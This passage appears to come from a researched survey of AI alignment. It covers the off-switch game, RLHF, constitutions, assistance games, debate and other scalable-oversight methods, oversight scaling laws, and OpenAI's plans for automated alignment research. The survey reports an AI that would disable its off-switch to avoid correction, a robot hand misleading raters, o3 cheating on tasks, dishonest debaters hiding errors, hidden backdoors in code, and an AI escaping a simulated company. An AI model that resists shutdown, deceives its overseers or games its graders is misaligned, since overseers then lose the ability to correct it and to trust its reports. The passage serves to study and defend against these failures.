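In the off-switch game, the robot can learn what the human wants only by waiting for the human's decision. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledged that other sources of information could change the result. Suppose the robot could disable its switch, study its owner until it knew for certain whether the holiday was welcome, and only then decide. This plan is worth 6 points, compared with 5 for waiting for the fallible owner.

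MIRI's researchers turned this into a general objection, which they called the problem of fully updated deference. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) illustrates it with an AI that has wrongly concluded that people want the universe full of paperclips and is unsure only of the color. Such an AI has a reason to ask people for their favorite color, but none to let them switch it off, because they would then make something other than paperclips.

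The blog also published an exchange between Russell and Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI. Russell objected that this AI is certain of something false, which could happen only if its designers had ruled out every other possibility from the start. He added that if the AI's final estimate were only 0.1 percent off, people would still get at least 99.9 percent of the possible benefit. Yudkowsky doubted that anyone could write a learning rule that came so close. He also thought that even a perfect rule would only make correcting the AI unnecessary, without making it possible.

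Russell's answer depends on designers getting the range of possibilities right. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) constructs cases in which programming errors in that range remove the robot's incentive to obey a shutdown command. Soares and Fallenstein had also warned that a machine with uncertain values would resist changes to the framework it used for learning them. Uncertainty therefore helps when a machine has not yet learned enough, but it does not fix a faulty way of learning. Carey wanted shutdown to depend on fewer assumptions, such as only that one small, verified module works correctly.

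Another difficulty was that nobody knew how to build this kind of uncertainty into a large neural network. Russell replied that other kinds of AI might allow it, but the leading systems were neural networks, and their developers had already found another way to use human judgments.

### Learning from comparisons

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) relies on the fact that people can often recognize a good answer more easily than they can write one or define what makes it good. Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divide it into three steps, which developers usually repeat:

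1. Collect feedback. A pretrained language model writes two answers to the same prompt, and a person picks the better one.
2. Train a reward model. This second network gives each answer a score, r, and training adjusts it until its scores agree with people's choices as well as possible.
3. Train the language model. Reinforcement learning makes answers with high scores more likely, usually with a penalty for moving too far from the original model.

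The usual method for the second step assumes that a person prefers answer A to answer B with probability σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). Training then minimizes the total of

loss = −log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected))

over all the comparisons. If the reward model gives the preferred answer 2 and the rejected one 1, it has predicted the person's choice with a probability of 73 percent, and the loss is 0.31. If it has the scores the wrong way round, the loss is 1.31, so training pushes them apart in the other direction. Only the difference between scores matters. An answer's score shows how it compares with other answers, not whether it is good.

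The formula treats disagreement between people as noise. If 60 out of 100 people prefer A, the loss is smallest when A scores about 0.4 higher than B, and the language model learns to produce more answers like A. The 40 people who preferred B have no separate influence, so it matters who the raters are. Casper and colleagues note that about half of the raters OpenAI reported working with were Filipino or Bangladeshi, and about half were aged 25 to 34.

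RLHF took little human labor, since the 20,000 hours of feedback used to train InstructGPT amount to about ten people working full-time for a year. But OpenAI reported in 2022 that InstructGPT sometimes failed to follow simple instructions, was not always truthful and did not reliably refuse harmful requests. Some customers found it less creative than the pretrained models.

A deeper problem is that RLHF rewards what people approve of, which is not always what they want. In one experiment described by Casper and colleagues, people watched a simulated robot hand on a flat screen and rated its attempts to grasp an object. The hand learned to move between the viewer and the object, because this looked like grasping on the screen. Better cameras can fix that case, but Casper and colleagues think models' ability to mislead the people who rate them is a fundamental limit of RLHF. This problem is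 more serious when models do work that people cannot judge.

### Constitutions and specifications

No one can tell from thousands of separate comparisons which principles a model is supposed to follow. In 2022, researchers at Anthropic introduced constitutional AI, which starts from a short list of written principles. The model answers a harmful request, criticizes its answer using one of the principles, and rewrites it. Developers fine-tune the model on the rewritten answers. The model then compares pairs of answers according to the principles, and its choices replace human ones in training the reward model. In the original work, the AI judged only harmlessness, and people still supplied the comparisons for helpfulness.

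The written documents have since become longer and more central. OpenAI first published its Model Spec in 2024 and has revised it several times. It ranks OpenAI's rules above instructions from companies that build on its models, and those companies' instructions above users'. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, relies less on rules. It absolutely prohibits a few things, such as helping to make biological weapons, but Anthropic mostly explains its reasons in it and asks the model to use judgment.

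The 2026 constitution also approaches the off-switch problem differently. In it, Anthropic asks Claude to give very high priority to not undermining human oversight, even when Claude is confident in its own judgment, because training may have given it flawed values without anyone, including Claude, noticing. In an assistance game, deference is supposed to follow from the robot's uncertainty. Asking for deference directly avoids the objection about fully updated deference, provided that training produces a model that behaves this way.

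One advantage of a written document is that outsiders can read it and object. But it would have been useless for the machines that MIRI's researchers imagined in 2014, because it depends on a reader who already understands words like "harm" and "honest". Language models understand these words, so designers no longer have to define them. Designers still have to decide whose principles to use and which principle takes priority when two conflict.

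### Assistance games in Minecraft

Research on assistance games continued while RLHF became standard practice. In *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018) found a much faster way to solve these games, and no longer had to assume that the human is perfectly rational. But the games stayed small, with about ten or fewer possible goals in most studies.

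*AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) introduced an assistance game with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. In a simplified version of the video game Minecraft, a person builds a house from a blueprint that the AI assistant can't see. They gain a point whenever either of them correctly places or removes a block, and lose a point for each mistake.

A standard learning algorithm failed at this. Most of its early guesses were wrong and lost points, so it learned to build almost nothing. AssistanceZero separates guessing the goal from acting on it. A neural network predicts which block belongs in each position and what the person will do next, and a search procedure like the one in AlphaZero uses these predictions to plan. The assistant also needed a realistic simulated person to practice with. Simulated people who maximized their reward built much faster than real ones, so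 Laidlaw and colleagues combined planning with imitation of recorded human play.

With this simulated partner, the assistant built about 26 percent of the house and cut the partner's actions from 245 to 179. An assistant that learned by imitating a human expert built only 3 percent. Real participants rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the imitator and 4.0 for a human expert. Participants were impressed by how it learned from corrections. When one of them broke one or two misplaced blocks, the assistant often removed the others.

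Laidlaw and colleagues showed that assistance games can work with an enormous number of possible goals, which many researchers had doubted. They did not compare their assistant with one trained by RLHF, because a rater can hardly judge a single action, such as a step to the left. The results therefore don't show that assistance games are better than RLHF.

For language models, Laidlaw and colleagues suggest having one model play a user with a hidden task while another judges whether the assistant completed it. The assistant would then have a reason to ask questions, which RLHF discourages because it usually rewards one answer at a time. It would also gain nothing by fooling the user, since the judge knows the real task. However, someone still has to write down the task for the judge, and most of what people want has no exact blueprint like the one for a Minecraft house. Researchers still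 study assistance games, but the main developers have not adopted them as their standard training method.

### Do language models refute the older worry?

Language models can answer many questions about what people want, and researchers disagree about what this means for older arguments that human values are hard to specify. The dispute goes back to Yudkowsky's *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007). In it, a person whose mother is trapped in a burning building has a device that can bring about any outcome they specify. They ask for her to be as far as possible from the center of the building. The building explodes and throws her body into the air. Each attempt to repair the wish leaves out something else, and Yudkowsky concluded that "there is no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality".

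Matthew Barnett (2023), in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, argued that GPT-4 should make MIRI's researchers more optimistic. Barnett agreed that they had never expected advanced AI to be ignorant of human values. But they had also described the separate problem of producing an explicit function that people could use to tell good outcomes from bad ones. Soares had written in 2016 that extracting preferences safely from a model of a human "would be no easy task". By 2023, anyone could ask GPT-4 whether an outcome was good and get an answer about as sensible as an ordinary person's. Barnett did not claim that GPT-4 cared about human values, only that this problem had turned out to be easier than MIRI expected.

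Yudkowsky replied in 2024 that the essay was about how much information has to get into a system's preferences, not its knowledge, perhaps the equivalent of 13,333 yes-or-no answers. A superintelligence would obviously know those answers, and Yudkowsky said he would have predicted this in 2007. A language model's ability to predict what people would say about the burning building shows that it has the knowledge, but not that a much more powerful system would act on it.

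Some readers objected that language models already do more than predict, since they usually carry out instructions as the user meant them. Another pointed out that machines came to understand human values before they were dangerously capable, so developers can try to train models to act on that understanding. If the understanding had come later, it would have been too late to use it in training. Barnett's post quotes Rob Bensinger of MIRI as conceding that he and Yudkowsky had not expected such good language abilities so early.

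The 2014 agenda supports both sides. Soares and Fallenstein wrote that understanding the intended goals would not be enough, as Yudkowsky says. They also treated constructing a training set for human values as a separate hard problem, and pretraining on ordinary text has made much of that work unnecessary, so Barnett is right about one component of the agenda. But an answer that is sensible in conversation may not be a safe target for a powerful optimizer, which will search for cases where the answer is wrong, as happens with overoptimized reward models. And o3 cheated on tasks even though it could identify cheating as something users didn't want, so a model's ability to identify what people want doesn't ensure that it will act accordingly.

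### The two training methods now in use

Pachocki makes a related distinction between goal alignment and value alignment. Goal alignment means an AI tries to do what someone has asked, including working out what they meant. Value alignment means it acts on good principles even when its instructions are unclear or conflict, or when someone tries to manipulate it. Most of the evidence that language models do what users intend concerns goal alignment, but Pachocki considers value alignment more important in the long term.

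Both training methods that Pachocki criticizes, rewarding good behavior and building on good conduct learned from text, aim at value alignment. To reward good behavior, developers have a judge, usually another AI, check the model's actions against a preference model, a specification or a constitution. Pachocki worries that training will leave out some situations, and Soares and Fallenstein had the same worry about their training set in 2014. Written principles reduce this problem because a model can apply them to cases that nobody listed, but they don't guarantee that it will.

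Developers build on what a model has learned from text by writing training material that encourages good conduct, or by steering the model toward the kind of well-behaved character found in that text. Later training on very hard goals can undo the effect, and Pachocki thinks this probably happened in recent cybersecurity incidents involving another company's model. OpenAI works on both methods and on combinations of them, and Pachocki reports that GPT-6 Astra is significantly better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol. He also warns that such progress may not stay far enough ahead of the growth in models' capabilities.

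## Supervising AI on work people cannot judge

Training on human judgments works only if the judges can tell good work from bad. Someone who has read an article can judge a summary of it, but nobody can reliably judge a million lines of unfamiliar code or a plan for a whole economy. Researchers call the attempt to get around this limit scalable oversight. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" used the term in 2016 for an easier problem, in which people could judge the work but lacked the time.

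### A shortage of time

Amodei and colleagues imagined scoring a cleaning robot by how happy its user would be after inspecting the office for a few hours. Nobody can spend hours inspecting the result of every training attempt, so designers use signals that are quicker to check, such as whether any dirt is visible. A robot trained only on those signals may hide dirt under the rug instead of removing it.

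Amodei and colleagues suggested semi-supervised reinforcement learning. An ordinary agent receives a reward in every episode, or complete attempt at the task. A semi-supervised agent sees its reward for only a small share of episodes, although its performance in all of them counts. If a robot cleans an office 10,000 times and a person inspects it thoroughly after 100 of them, a simple learner ignores the other 9,900 attempts and improves very slowly. A better one uses the 100 inspections to learn which easily obtained signals predict the result, and when. These might include the user's answer to "is the room clean?" The robot can then score the remaining attempts itself. It should also learn not to hide dirt, because doing so would make the user's answer a less reliable predictor of the inspection result. In the version they found most interesting, the agent also chooses which attempts to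 have inspected.

Semi-supervised RL faded as a separate topic because it was absorbed into reward modeling, which served the same purpose. A reward model fitted to a limited number of human judgments can score any number of further attempts. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) covered the demand on human time in one short paragraph, which proposed training a model to predict the judge's decisions.

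However, a reward model cannot correct a mistake that every inspector makes, and the term "scalable oversight" came to refer to this harder problem. Overman and Bayati credit the 2016 paper with the question of how to supervise AI systems whose capabilities may exceed the evaluator's. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) cites the same paper on supervising systems more intelligent than humans.

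### Three proposals from 2018

Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, who both co-wrote "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016), also helped write two of the best-known proposals for supervising AI on work people cannot judge unaided. A group led by Jan Leike at DeepMind wrote another, and all three use AI to help a person judge AI.

In iterated amplification, a person answers a hard question by splitting it into easier ones and giving these to copies of the AI in training. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, give the example of comparing two designs for a city's transit system. One copy estimates the costs, another looks for passengers whom a design would serve badly, and the person weighs their findings. Four processes then run side by side:

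1. The person splits up questions, collects the AI's answers to the parts and combines them.
2. A second model learns to imitate how the person splits questions and combines answers, which saves the person's time.
3. This imitator works with copies of the AI to answer many more questions.
4. The AI learns to give the resulting answers directly, without splitting up the question.

At first the AI answers at random, so it can't help the person. Once it has learned to answer easy questions, the person can use it to answer slightly harder ones, which it then learns to answer too. If all goes well, the AI eventually approximates the conclusions an enormous team of people would reach, without anyone having to assemble that team.

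Christiano and colleagues tried this on five toy problems. One was to work out where an item ends up after the same shuffle of up to 64 items is repeated many times. To find where an item is after 20 shuffles, the AI can be asked where it is after 10, and then where an item in that position ends up after another 10. On all five problems, the AI learned almost as quickly as a model trained on the correct answers. It needed between 6,000 and 24,000 demonstrations of how to split a question, whereas the other model needed tens of millions of correct answers. But a short program split the questions, so the experiment gave no evidence about whether people can split real questions.

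Iterated amplification assumes that a person coordinating several copies of the AI can do better than one copy alone. The advantage can be small, because the AI can learn from even a 10 percent improvement.

In debate, two AI systems answer the same question and take turns making short statements. A person decides which of them gave the most true and useful information, and training rewards the winner. In an example from Irving and colleagues, the question is where to go on vacation. Alice suggests Alaska and Bob suggests Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the person's passport won't arrive in time, and Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The person follows only this one line of argument, in which each side has chosen its best reply, until it reaches a point they can settle themselves.

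The plan depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which is true of counting primes. Suppose Alice says there are seven primes up to 16, when there are six (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13). The judge can add and can check whether a single number is prime, but has no time to count them all. At each step, Alice has to divide her total between the two halves of the range, and Bob chooses which half to dispute.

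| Range in dispute | Alice's total | How Alice divides it | Bob disputes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 16 | 7 | 4 up to 8, and 3 from 9 to 16 | 9 to 16 |
| 9 to 16 | 3 | 1 up to 12, and 2 from 13 to 16 | 13 to 16 |
| 13 to 16 | 2 | 1 up to 14, and 1 from 15 to 16 | 15 to 16 |
| 15 to 16 | 1 | 15 is prime and 16 is not | 15 |

The judge sees that 15 is 3 × 5, and Alice loses. She had to lie at every step, because the true numbers would not have added up to her total. Each step halves the range, so a debate about the primes up to a billion would take only about 30 steps.

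Irving and colleagues proved a general version of this result. A judge who can only check a proposed solution can supervise problems in the class NP, whose solutions are quick to verify. With perfect debaters, the same judge can supervise every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer could solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it took. The proof assumes the debaters have unlimited computing power, so they never overlook a lie.

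They also tested debate on pictures of handwritten digits, with a neural network as the judge. When the judge saw six randomly chosen pixels of a picture, it named the right digit 59.4 percent of the time. When an honest debater and a liar took turns choosing the pixels, and the liar had to name a false digit in advance, the judge sided with the honest debater for 88.9 percent of the pictures. This fell to 74.4 percent if any wrong guess by the judge counted as a win for the liar.

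The DeepMind proposal, recursive reward modeling, extends Leike and colleagues' reward-modeling agenda. Developers first train an assistant on tasks that people can judge unaided. That assistant then helps people judge a harder task, and the AI trained on that task helps them judge the next. For example, someone training an AI to write fantasy novels could not read every draft. Assistants could summarize the plot, check the grammar and describe how the characters develop, all tasks that people can judge fairly easily.

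Using AI assistants to help people judge another AI's work is effective only if judging the work is easier than doing it. Leike and colleagues noted that this may not be true of yes-or-no questions, where checking an answer can take as much work as finding it, unless the AI also has to explain its answer. The assistants must also check everything that matters. If none of them checks whether a novel's plot comes from another book, the AI writing it may learn to copy plots. Leike and colleagues left open whether an assistant's small mistakes would lead to larger ones in the AI it helped to train.

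### Obfuscated arguments

In the second half of 2019, a team at OpenAI tested ways for people to get correct answers from experts whose work they could not judge. *Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes this research, which grew out of the debate proposal. Language models were not yet good enough to debate, so people played both the debaters and the judges. Many of the questions were about physics.

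Dishonest debaters avoided precise answers and used words that could mean several things. The researchers found remedies for both tricks. To counter ambiguity, they added cross-examination, which lets a debater question a copy of its opponent saved when the opponent made a statement. The copy has no record of which part of the argument the debate later turned to, so it can't adjust its meaning to fit that part.

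In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano reported a problem they could not fix. A dishonest debater can often build a long argument with a fatal error that neither side can find. Bob won the debate about primes only because he always knew which half of the range contained the lie.

Barnes and Christiano illustrate the problem with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is extremely hard to factor. The honest debater shows that it is not prime, using a test that does not require finding its factors. The liar chooses a number X and argues that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none above X. One of these claims must be false, but the honest debater would have to factor the number to know which. The liar can also say that the honest proof must contain a mistake somewhere. Barnes and Christiano did not expect this particular trick to work, because a judge could learn that testing a number is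 much easier than factoring it. But as far as they could tell, a debater could build misleading arguments that looked like honest ones for every physics question they had studied.

The liar builds such an argument by supporting a wrong answer with a claim that has about a 50 percent chance of being true anyway, then supporting that claim in the same way, and so on. The liar doesn't need to know which claims are false. If one step in 1,000 is wrong, a judge who checks 20 steps at random has only a 2 percent chance of finding it. An honest argument of the same length would usually look the same.

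The PSPACE theorem remains true, but real debaters have limited computing power. Barnes and Christiano concluded that a judge can essentially trust only conclusions that the debaters could verify with their own resources. They thought the problem might limit iterated amplification in the same way. According to *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, an AI's reasoning may be short but become too long for the AI to write out when broken into steps that people can judge.

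### AI-written critiques

Recursive reward modeling was the easiest of the proposals to try with real users. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI trained language models to point out flaws in summaries. One critique was that a summary placed a story in a medieval kingdom without mentioning that the setting was a video game. People who saw the model's critiques found about 50 percent more flaws than people who worked alone. The critiques also helped people find flaws in summaries that other people had written to mislead.

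Saunders and colleagues found that larger models wrote more helpful critiques, even though their own summaries were harder to criticize. But models could sometimes identify an answer as flawed without producing a critique that showed why, and there was no clear sign that this gap closed as models grew. The gap matters for oversight because a supervisor needs to know about the flaws a model can detect, including any it doesn't report.

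In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained CriticGPT, a model related to GPT-4, to review code. Contractors inserted bugs into code written by ChatGPT and recorded them, so the researchers knew what a good review should mention. On code with naturally occurring ChatGPT errors, people preferred CriticGPT's reviews to human ones in 63 percent of cases. The human reviewers had a median of five years' experience with the programming language and typically spent about 50 minutes on a review. CriticGPT also found errors in hundreds of answers in ChatGPT's training data that people had rated "flawless".

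CriticGPT sometimes reported bugs that did not exist, which could mislead a reviewer who trusted it. People working with CriticGPT found about as many real bugs as it did alone and reported fewer imaginary ones. These results are useful, but the contractors could understand the code once someone pointed out the bug. If the work is beyond any reviewer, a person might not be able to tell a real flaw from an invented one.

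### Debates between language models

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan, Hughes and colleagues had two copies of a language model read a science-fiction story and argue for different answers to a question about it. The judge chose between the two answers without reading the story. Debaters could quote the story, and software marked which quotations were genuine. For comparison, Khan and colleagues used "consultancy", in which the judge questions a single model that argues for one answer, which is wrong half the time.

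| Judge | Correct without help | Correct after consultancy | Correct after debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| Person | 60% | 78% | 88% |

More persuasive debaters made the AI judges more accurate, while more persuasive consultants made them less accurate. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) had found a similar pattern when comparing humans with AI. The humans, who were more skilled, improved results in debate but worsened them in consultancy. These findings are good evidence that an opponent makes persuasive skill less dangerous, at least when there is a text to quote from.

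However, a judge who has not read a story is only missing information, while people supervising very capable AI would also be worse at reasoning than the AI. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) therefore tested debate on nine tasks, including mathematics, coding and logic, with 128 questions for each. Judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy on all nine. They were also more accurate with debate than when answering alone if the debaters could see a text that the judge could not. When both had the same information, debate gave weaker judges little or no advantage over answering alone.

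Kenton and colleagues also let a consultant choose which answer to defend. The judge was then as easily convinced when the consultant was wrong as when it was right, so rewards based on these judgments could reinforce the model's mistakes. When an opponent argued the other side, the judge was much better at spotting wrong answers.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* reports five later experiments on how well people judge arguments by AI, with 507 participants and questions about 10 scientific and technological discoveries. Debate raised the accuracy of human judges from 41.3 to 57.6 percent. It made weaker AI judges better in some settings and worse in others.

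In the other, *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), AI systems argued with people one to one. When people were unsure of the answer, the systems were as persuasive for falsehoods as for truths. They were less persuasive for falsehoods only when people were already confident of the truth. No second AI was there to refute the falsehoods, so the study doesn't test the central claim of debate. But it suggests that people who are unsure can't rely on falsehoods sounding less convincing than truths.

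Kenton and colleagues only instructed their models to debate, whereas the theory concerns models trained on the judge's decisions until neither can improve. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) comes closer to training by comparing the rewards a weaker judge gives a stronger model's answers after a debate, after a consultancy, and after seeing only the answer. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) proposes replacing fixed opponents with models that disagree at first and then look for the truth together. Neither model then has to defend an answer it thinks is wrong, but they also lose the incentive to expose each other's mistakes.

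### Weak-to-strong generalization

All these methods try to improve the judge. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI (2023) asked how far a model could surpass a judge who stayed weak. They could not experiment with superhuman AI, so they used a small model in place of the human supervisor and a large model in place of the superhuman model.

They first trained the small model on correct answers and had it label new examples, mistakes included. They then trained the large model on these labels. For comparison, they trained another copy of the large model on correct answers, which showed how well it could do with perfect supervision. The "performance gap recovered" is

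PGR = (weak-to-strong − weak) / (strong ceiling − weak)

If the small model is right 60 percent of the time, the large model trained on its labels is right 75 percent of the time, and the large model trained on correct answers is right 90 percent of the time, the performance gap recovered (PGR) is (75 − 60) / (90 − 60) = 0.5. A large model that copied all of the small model's mistakes would score 0.

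GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the gap on language tasks when its teacher was at the level of GPT-2. Burns and colleagues thought this was possible because a large model has already learned such tasks in pretraining, so the labels are needed mainly to specify which task to do. GPT-4 recovered nearly 80 percent of the gap when they added a term to the training objective that encouraged it to be confident in its own predictions, even when they differed from its teacher's. In the example above, it would then answer about 84 percent of the questions correctly.

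Results were much worse when the large model had to learn which of ChatGPT's answers people prefer. This was the task closest to how developers train models, and Burns and colleagues concluded that methods like RLHF may work poorly for superhuman models without further improvements.

"Weak-to-Strong Generalization" describes two ways in which its experiment, which used a small neural network to supervise GPT-4, may have been too easy. GPT-4 had read many texts by people who could do the tasks well, but no such texts exist for work beyond human ability. A future model will probably also understand people well enough to predict their mistakes, so it could learn to give the answer a human supervisor would approve. A model is less likely to learn this when its supervisor is a small neural network with odd errors.

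Later work gives more reason for caution. On an image-recognition test, *Co-Supervised Learning* (2024) found that the share of the gap recovered fell steadily as the teacher grew weaker relative to the student, so the method worked worst in the case closest to its intended use. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) attributes the main limits to the weak teacher and the training objective, and warns that too much training on weak labels makes the strong model fit the teacher's errors.

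### Prover-estimator debate

Theorists returned to the problem of obfuscated arguments. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) offers a guarantee for honest debaters with limited computing power, but the debaters have to write out the entire argument in a form that people can judge. For a large program, this would mean explaining every piece of the code.

In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) found a way to keep debates short. One AI, the prover, breaks its claim into parts. The other, the estimator, only has to say how probable each part is. The prover then picks one of these probabilities and argues that it is too high or too low. If neither side can find a mistake, the estimator wins.

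For example, a prover might defend a faulty program with 100 independent claims that must all be true. The estimator cannot tell which claims, if any, are false, so it gives each one a 99 percent probability of being true. The probability that all are true is then 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 percent, and the argument fails. To prevent this, the prover would have to show that the estimator is clearly wrong about a particular claim, which it can't do if it cannot locate the fault either.

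An honest prover with an equally fragile argument would lose too. It needs an argument that doesn't depend on small changes in the probabilities, for instance one with enough tests of the program that no single test is decisive. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call such arguments stable, and proved that an honest prover with a stable argument can win. They also proved that even without stability, an honest estimator wins on average against a dishonest prover, using a similar amount of computation. The judge rejects a true claim that has no stable argument, which is safer than accepting a false claim but makes the method less useful. Nobody knows how many important claims have stable arguments that an AI could find.

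An early version of the proof defined stability in a way that made the main theorem wrong, and three of the paper's authors found and fixed the error. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) then introduced a simpler protocol for the same class of problems, with guarantees that hold in the worst case and not just on average. It also proves that no protocol can do better without assuming more about human judgments.

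Irving worked on prover-estimator debate at the UK government's AI Security Institute. The alignment part of the institute's research agenda grew out of *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025). A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use. The sketch helped to show which evidence was missing, and it concludes that the argument is "not strong with current techniques". A theorem about debate can supply only part of a safety case. Developers would also need evidence that training had produced honest debaters and that the debaters would stay honest in use.

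### The odds of successful oversight

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to measure how the chance of successful oversight changes as the AI under supervision becomes more capable. They had language models play four games in which one side, the "Guard", tries to stop the other, the "Houdini". Both sides receive Elo ratings, as in chess, and the Guard's chance of winning is

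p = 1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400))

where G and H are the two ratings in that game. Equal players each win half the time, and a Guard rated 400 points lower wins about 9 percent of the time.

A model's rating in a game can rise faster or slower than its general ability. Engels and colleagues estimated how the two are related and used the results to study nested oversight, in which a trusted model supervises a somewhat stronger one, which then supervises a stronger one still. Smaller steps are easier, but every step has to succeed. If two steps each have an 80 percent chance of success, both succeed only 64 percent of the time. The table gives their estimates for a total gap of 400 points in general ability.

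| Game | What the Guard has to do | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Judge which debater is right | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Identify a secret killer among the players | 13.5% |
| Backdoor code | Find a harmful function hidden in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a simulated company | 9.4% |

Debate did best because more capable models were better judges but hardly better at winning debates. All the success rates fell for stronger systems. Engels and colleagues also assumed that debaters oppose each other, although advanced AI systems might cooperate to deceive the judge. The games are crude and the models are now old, so the exact percentages matter less than the method. Still, a success rate near one half is far below what other industries accept. Engels and colleagues note that American rules require the risk of damage to a nuclear reactor's core to stay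 below 1 in 10,000 per year.

### Grading by written rules

Developers mostly use a simpler method, similar to constitutional AI, in which an AI grader scores a model's work against written rules or a checklist. A checklist for medical questions might give points for advising emergency care when needed and deduct points for inventing a dose. If a program can check the work, for example by running software tests or verifying a mathematical proof, developers can use the program instead.

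AI now routinely helps to judge AI, as recursive reward modeling proposed. But in Leike and colleagues' version, the assistant helped a person, who then gave the feedback. Today an AI grader often decides alone, and no opposing AI is rewarded for finding flaws in the work, as one would be in debate. Researchers still study debate and weak-to-strong generalization. Iterated amplification is probably no longer pursued in its original form, though researchers still cite it and many methods rely on splitting up tasks.

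AI graders make it practical to oversee every training example, as Amodei and colleagues wanted in 2016. It is less clear that they solve the problem now called scalable oversight, which is supervising work that people cannot judge. Developers can compare a grader with human experts on work that the experts understand, but agreement on 95 percent of short answers is weak evidence of how well the grader would judge a million lines of code. On such work, developers have to hope that the grader generalizes beyond its human supervision. Burns and colleagues, who tested whether models generalize beyond weak supervision, got some of their poorest results on predicting human preferences.

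A grader may also share mistakes with the model it grades, especially if they belong to the same model family and were trained on similar data. Training can make this worse by rewarding flaws the grader misses. The experiments on o3 suggest that a high score may only mean the model has learned to produce what the grader scores highly.

People who use the finished model face a similar difficulty. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that someone deciding whether to accept a single model's answer is in much the same position as the judge in a consultancy, the arrangement that did worse than debate in the experiments. The paper proposes accepting an answer only if it passes a series of checks, each with a known limit on the chance that a false claim gets through. If a false claim has at most a 10 percent chance of passing each of three independent checks, it has at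 most a 0.1 percent chance of passing all three. Someone still has to find checks that work for the question and show that they don't all fail for the same reason.

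## Handing alignment research to AI

OpenAI's researchers wanted better oversight partly because they planned to have AI do alignment research, and people would have to judge the results. MIRI's researchers had taken the opposite view in 2014 and chosen problems that nobody could safely hand over to machines. In OpenAI's 2022 plan, Leike, Schulman and Wu expected an alignment method that works at any level of capability to be very hard to find, so they proposed building an AI system that could search for one faster and better than people can.

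### The argument of 2022

The first two pillars of OpenAI's plan, training AI on human feedback and training AI to help people evaluate AI, prepare for the third, which is training AI to do alignment research. Feedback would produce a model that tries to do what researchers ask, and AI assistance would help them check its work. Researchers would gradually do less research and more reviewing, until they could hand over "almost all of the cognitive labor". Each generation of AI would help align the next.

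The argument for the third pillar rests on three premises:

- Evaluating alignment research is much easier than producing it, especially with AI assistance. Someone who could never have invented a training method may still be able to test whether it makes models more honest.
- A narrow system is enough. It has to match people only in the skills that alignment research requires, and should be easier to align than a general-purpose system or one much smarter than humans.
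- Language models suit the job. They have already learned a lot about human values from text, and "out of the box" they are not agents with goals of their own. Many research tasks consist of writing text or code, so a model could do them without unrestricted access to the internet.

OpenAI also acknowledged five limitations of the plan. It gives too little weight to interpretability and robustness (reliable behavior on unusual or hostile inputs), and OpenAI said it was underinvesting in both. An AI assistant that helps with evaluation could amplify its own small biases and weaknesses. If AI changed abruptly, most lessons from models like InstructGPT might not carry over. The hardest part of alignment might have little to do with the training signal, which OpenAI was trying to improve. Finally, a model that can speed up alignment research might be no easier to align than artificial general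 intelligence (AGI). In that case, researchers would have to solve most of the problem before such a model could help.

### The Superalignment team

In July 2023, OpenAI turned the third pillar into a separate four-year program and promised the new Superalignment team 20 percent of the computing power the company had secured by then. Once the team had built a human-level AI alignment researcher, it could run many copies. To check that this AI researcher was trustworthy, the team planned to search automatically for bad behavior and study the model's internal computations. The team would also deliberately train some misaligned models to test whether its methods caught them.

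The team lasted about ten months. Sutskever and Leike left OpenAI in May 2024, and the company dissolved the team and moved its remaining members to other groups. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute" and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Fortune reported that the team never received the promised 20 percent of compute. Leike then joined Anthropic to lead work on the same topics, including automated alignment research.

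The team ended after less than a quarter of its four years, so its end is poor evidence about whether the plan could have worked. It does show that research inside a company depends on resources the company can withdraw.

OpenAI still plans to use AI for alignment research, but its goal is now an automated researcher that would work on AI research in general, including alignment. *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) gives March 2028 as the target date, about eight months after the Superalignment deadline. In 2022 the company wanted to hand over nearly all alignment work, whereas Altman and Pachocki (2026) write in *Built for broad benefit* that alignment researchers need AI systems to "iterate alongside us" and that automating everything would be dangerous.

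### The premises in 2026

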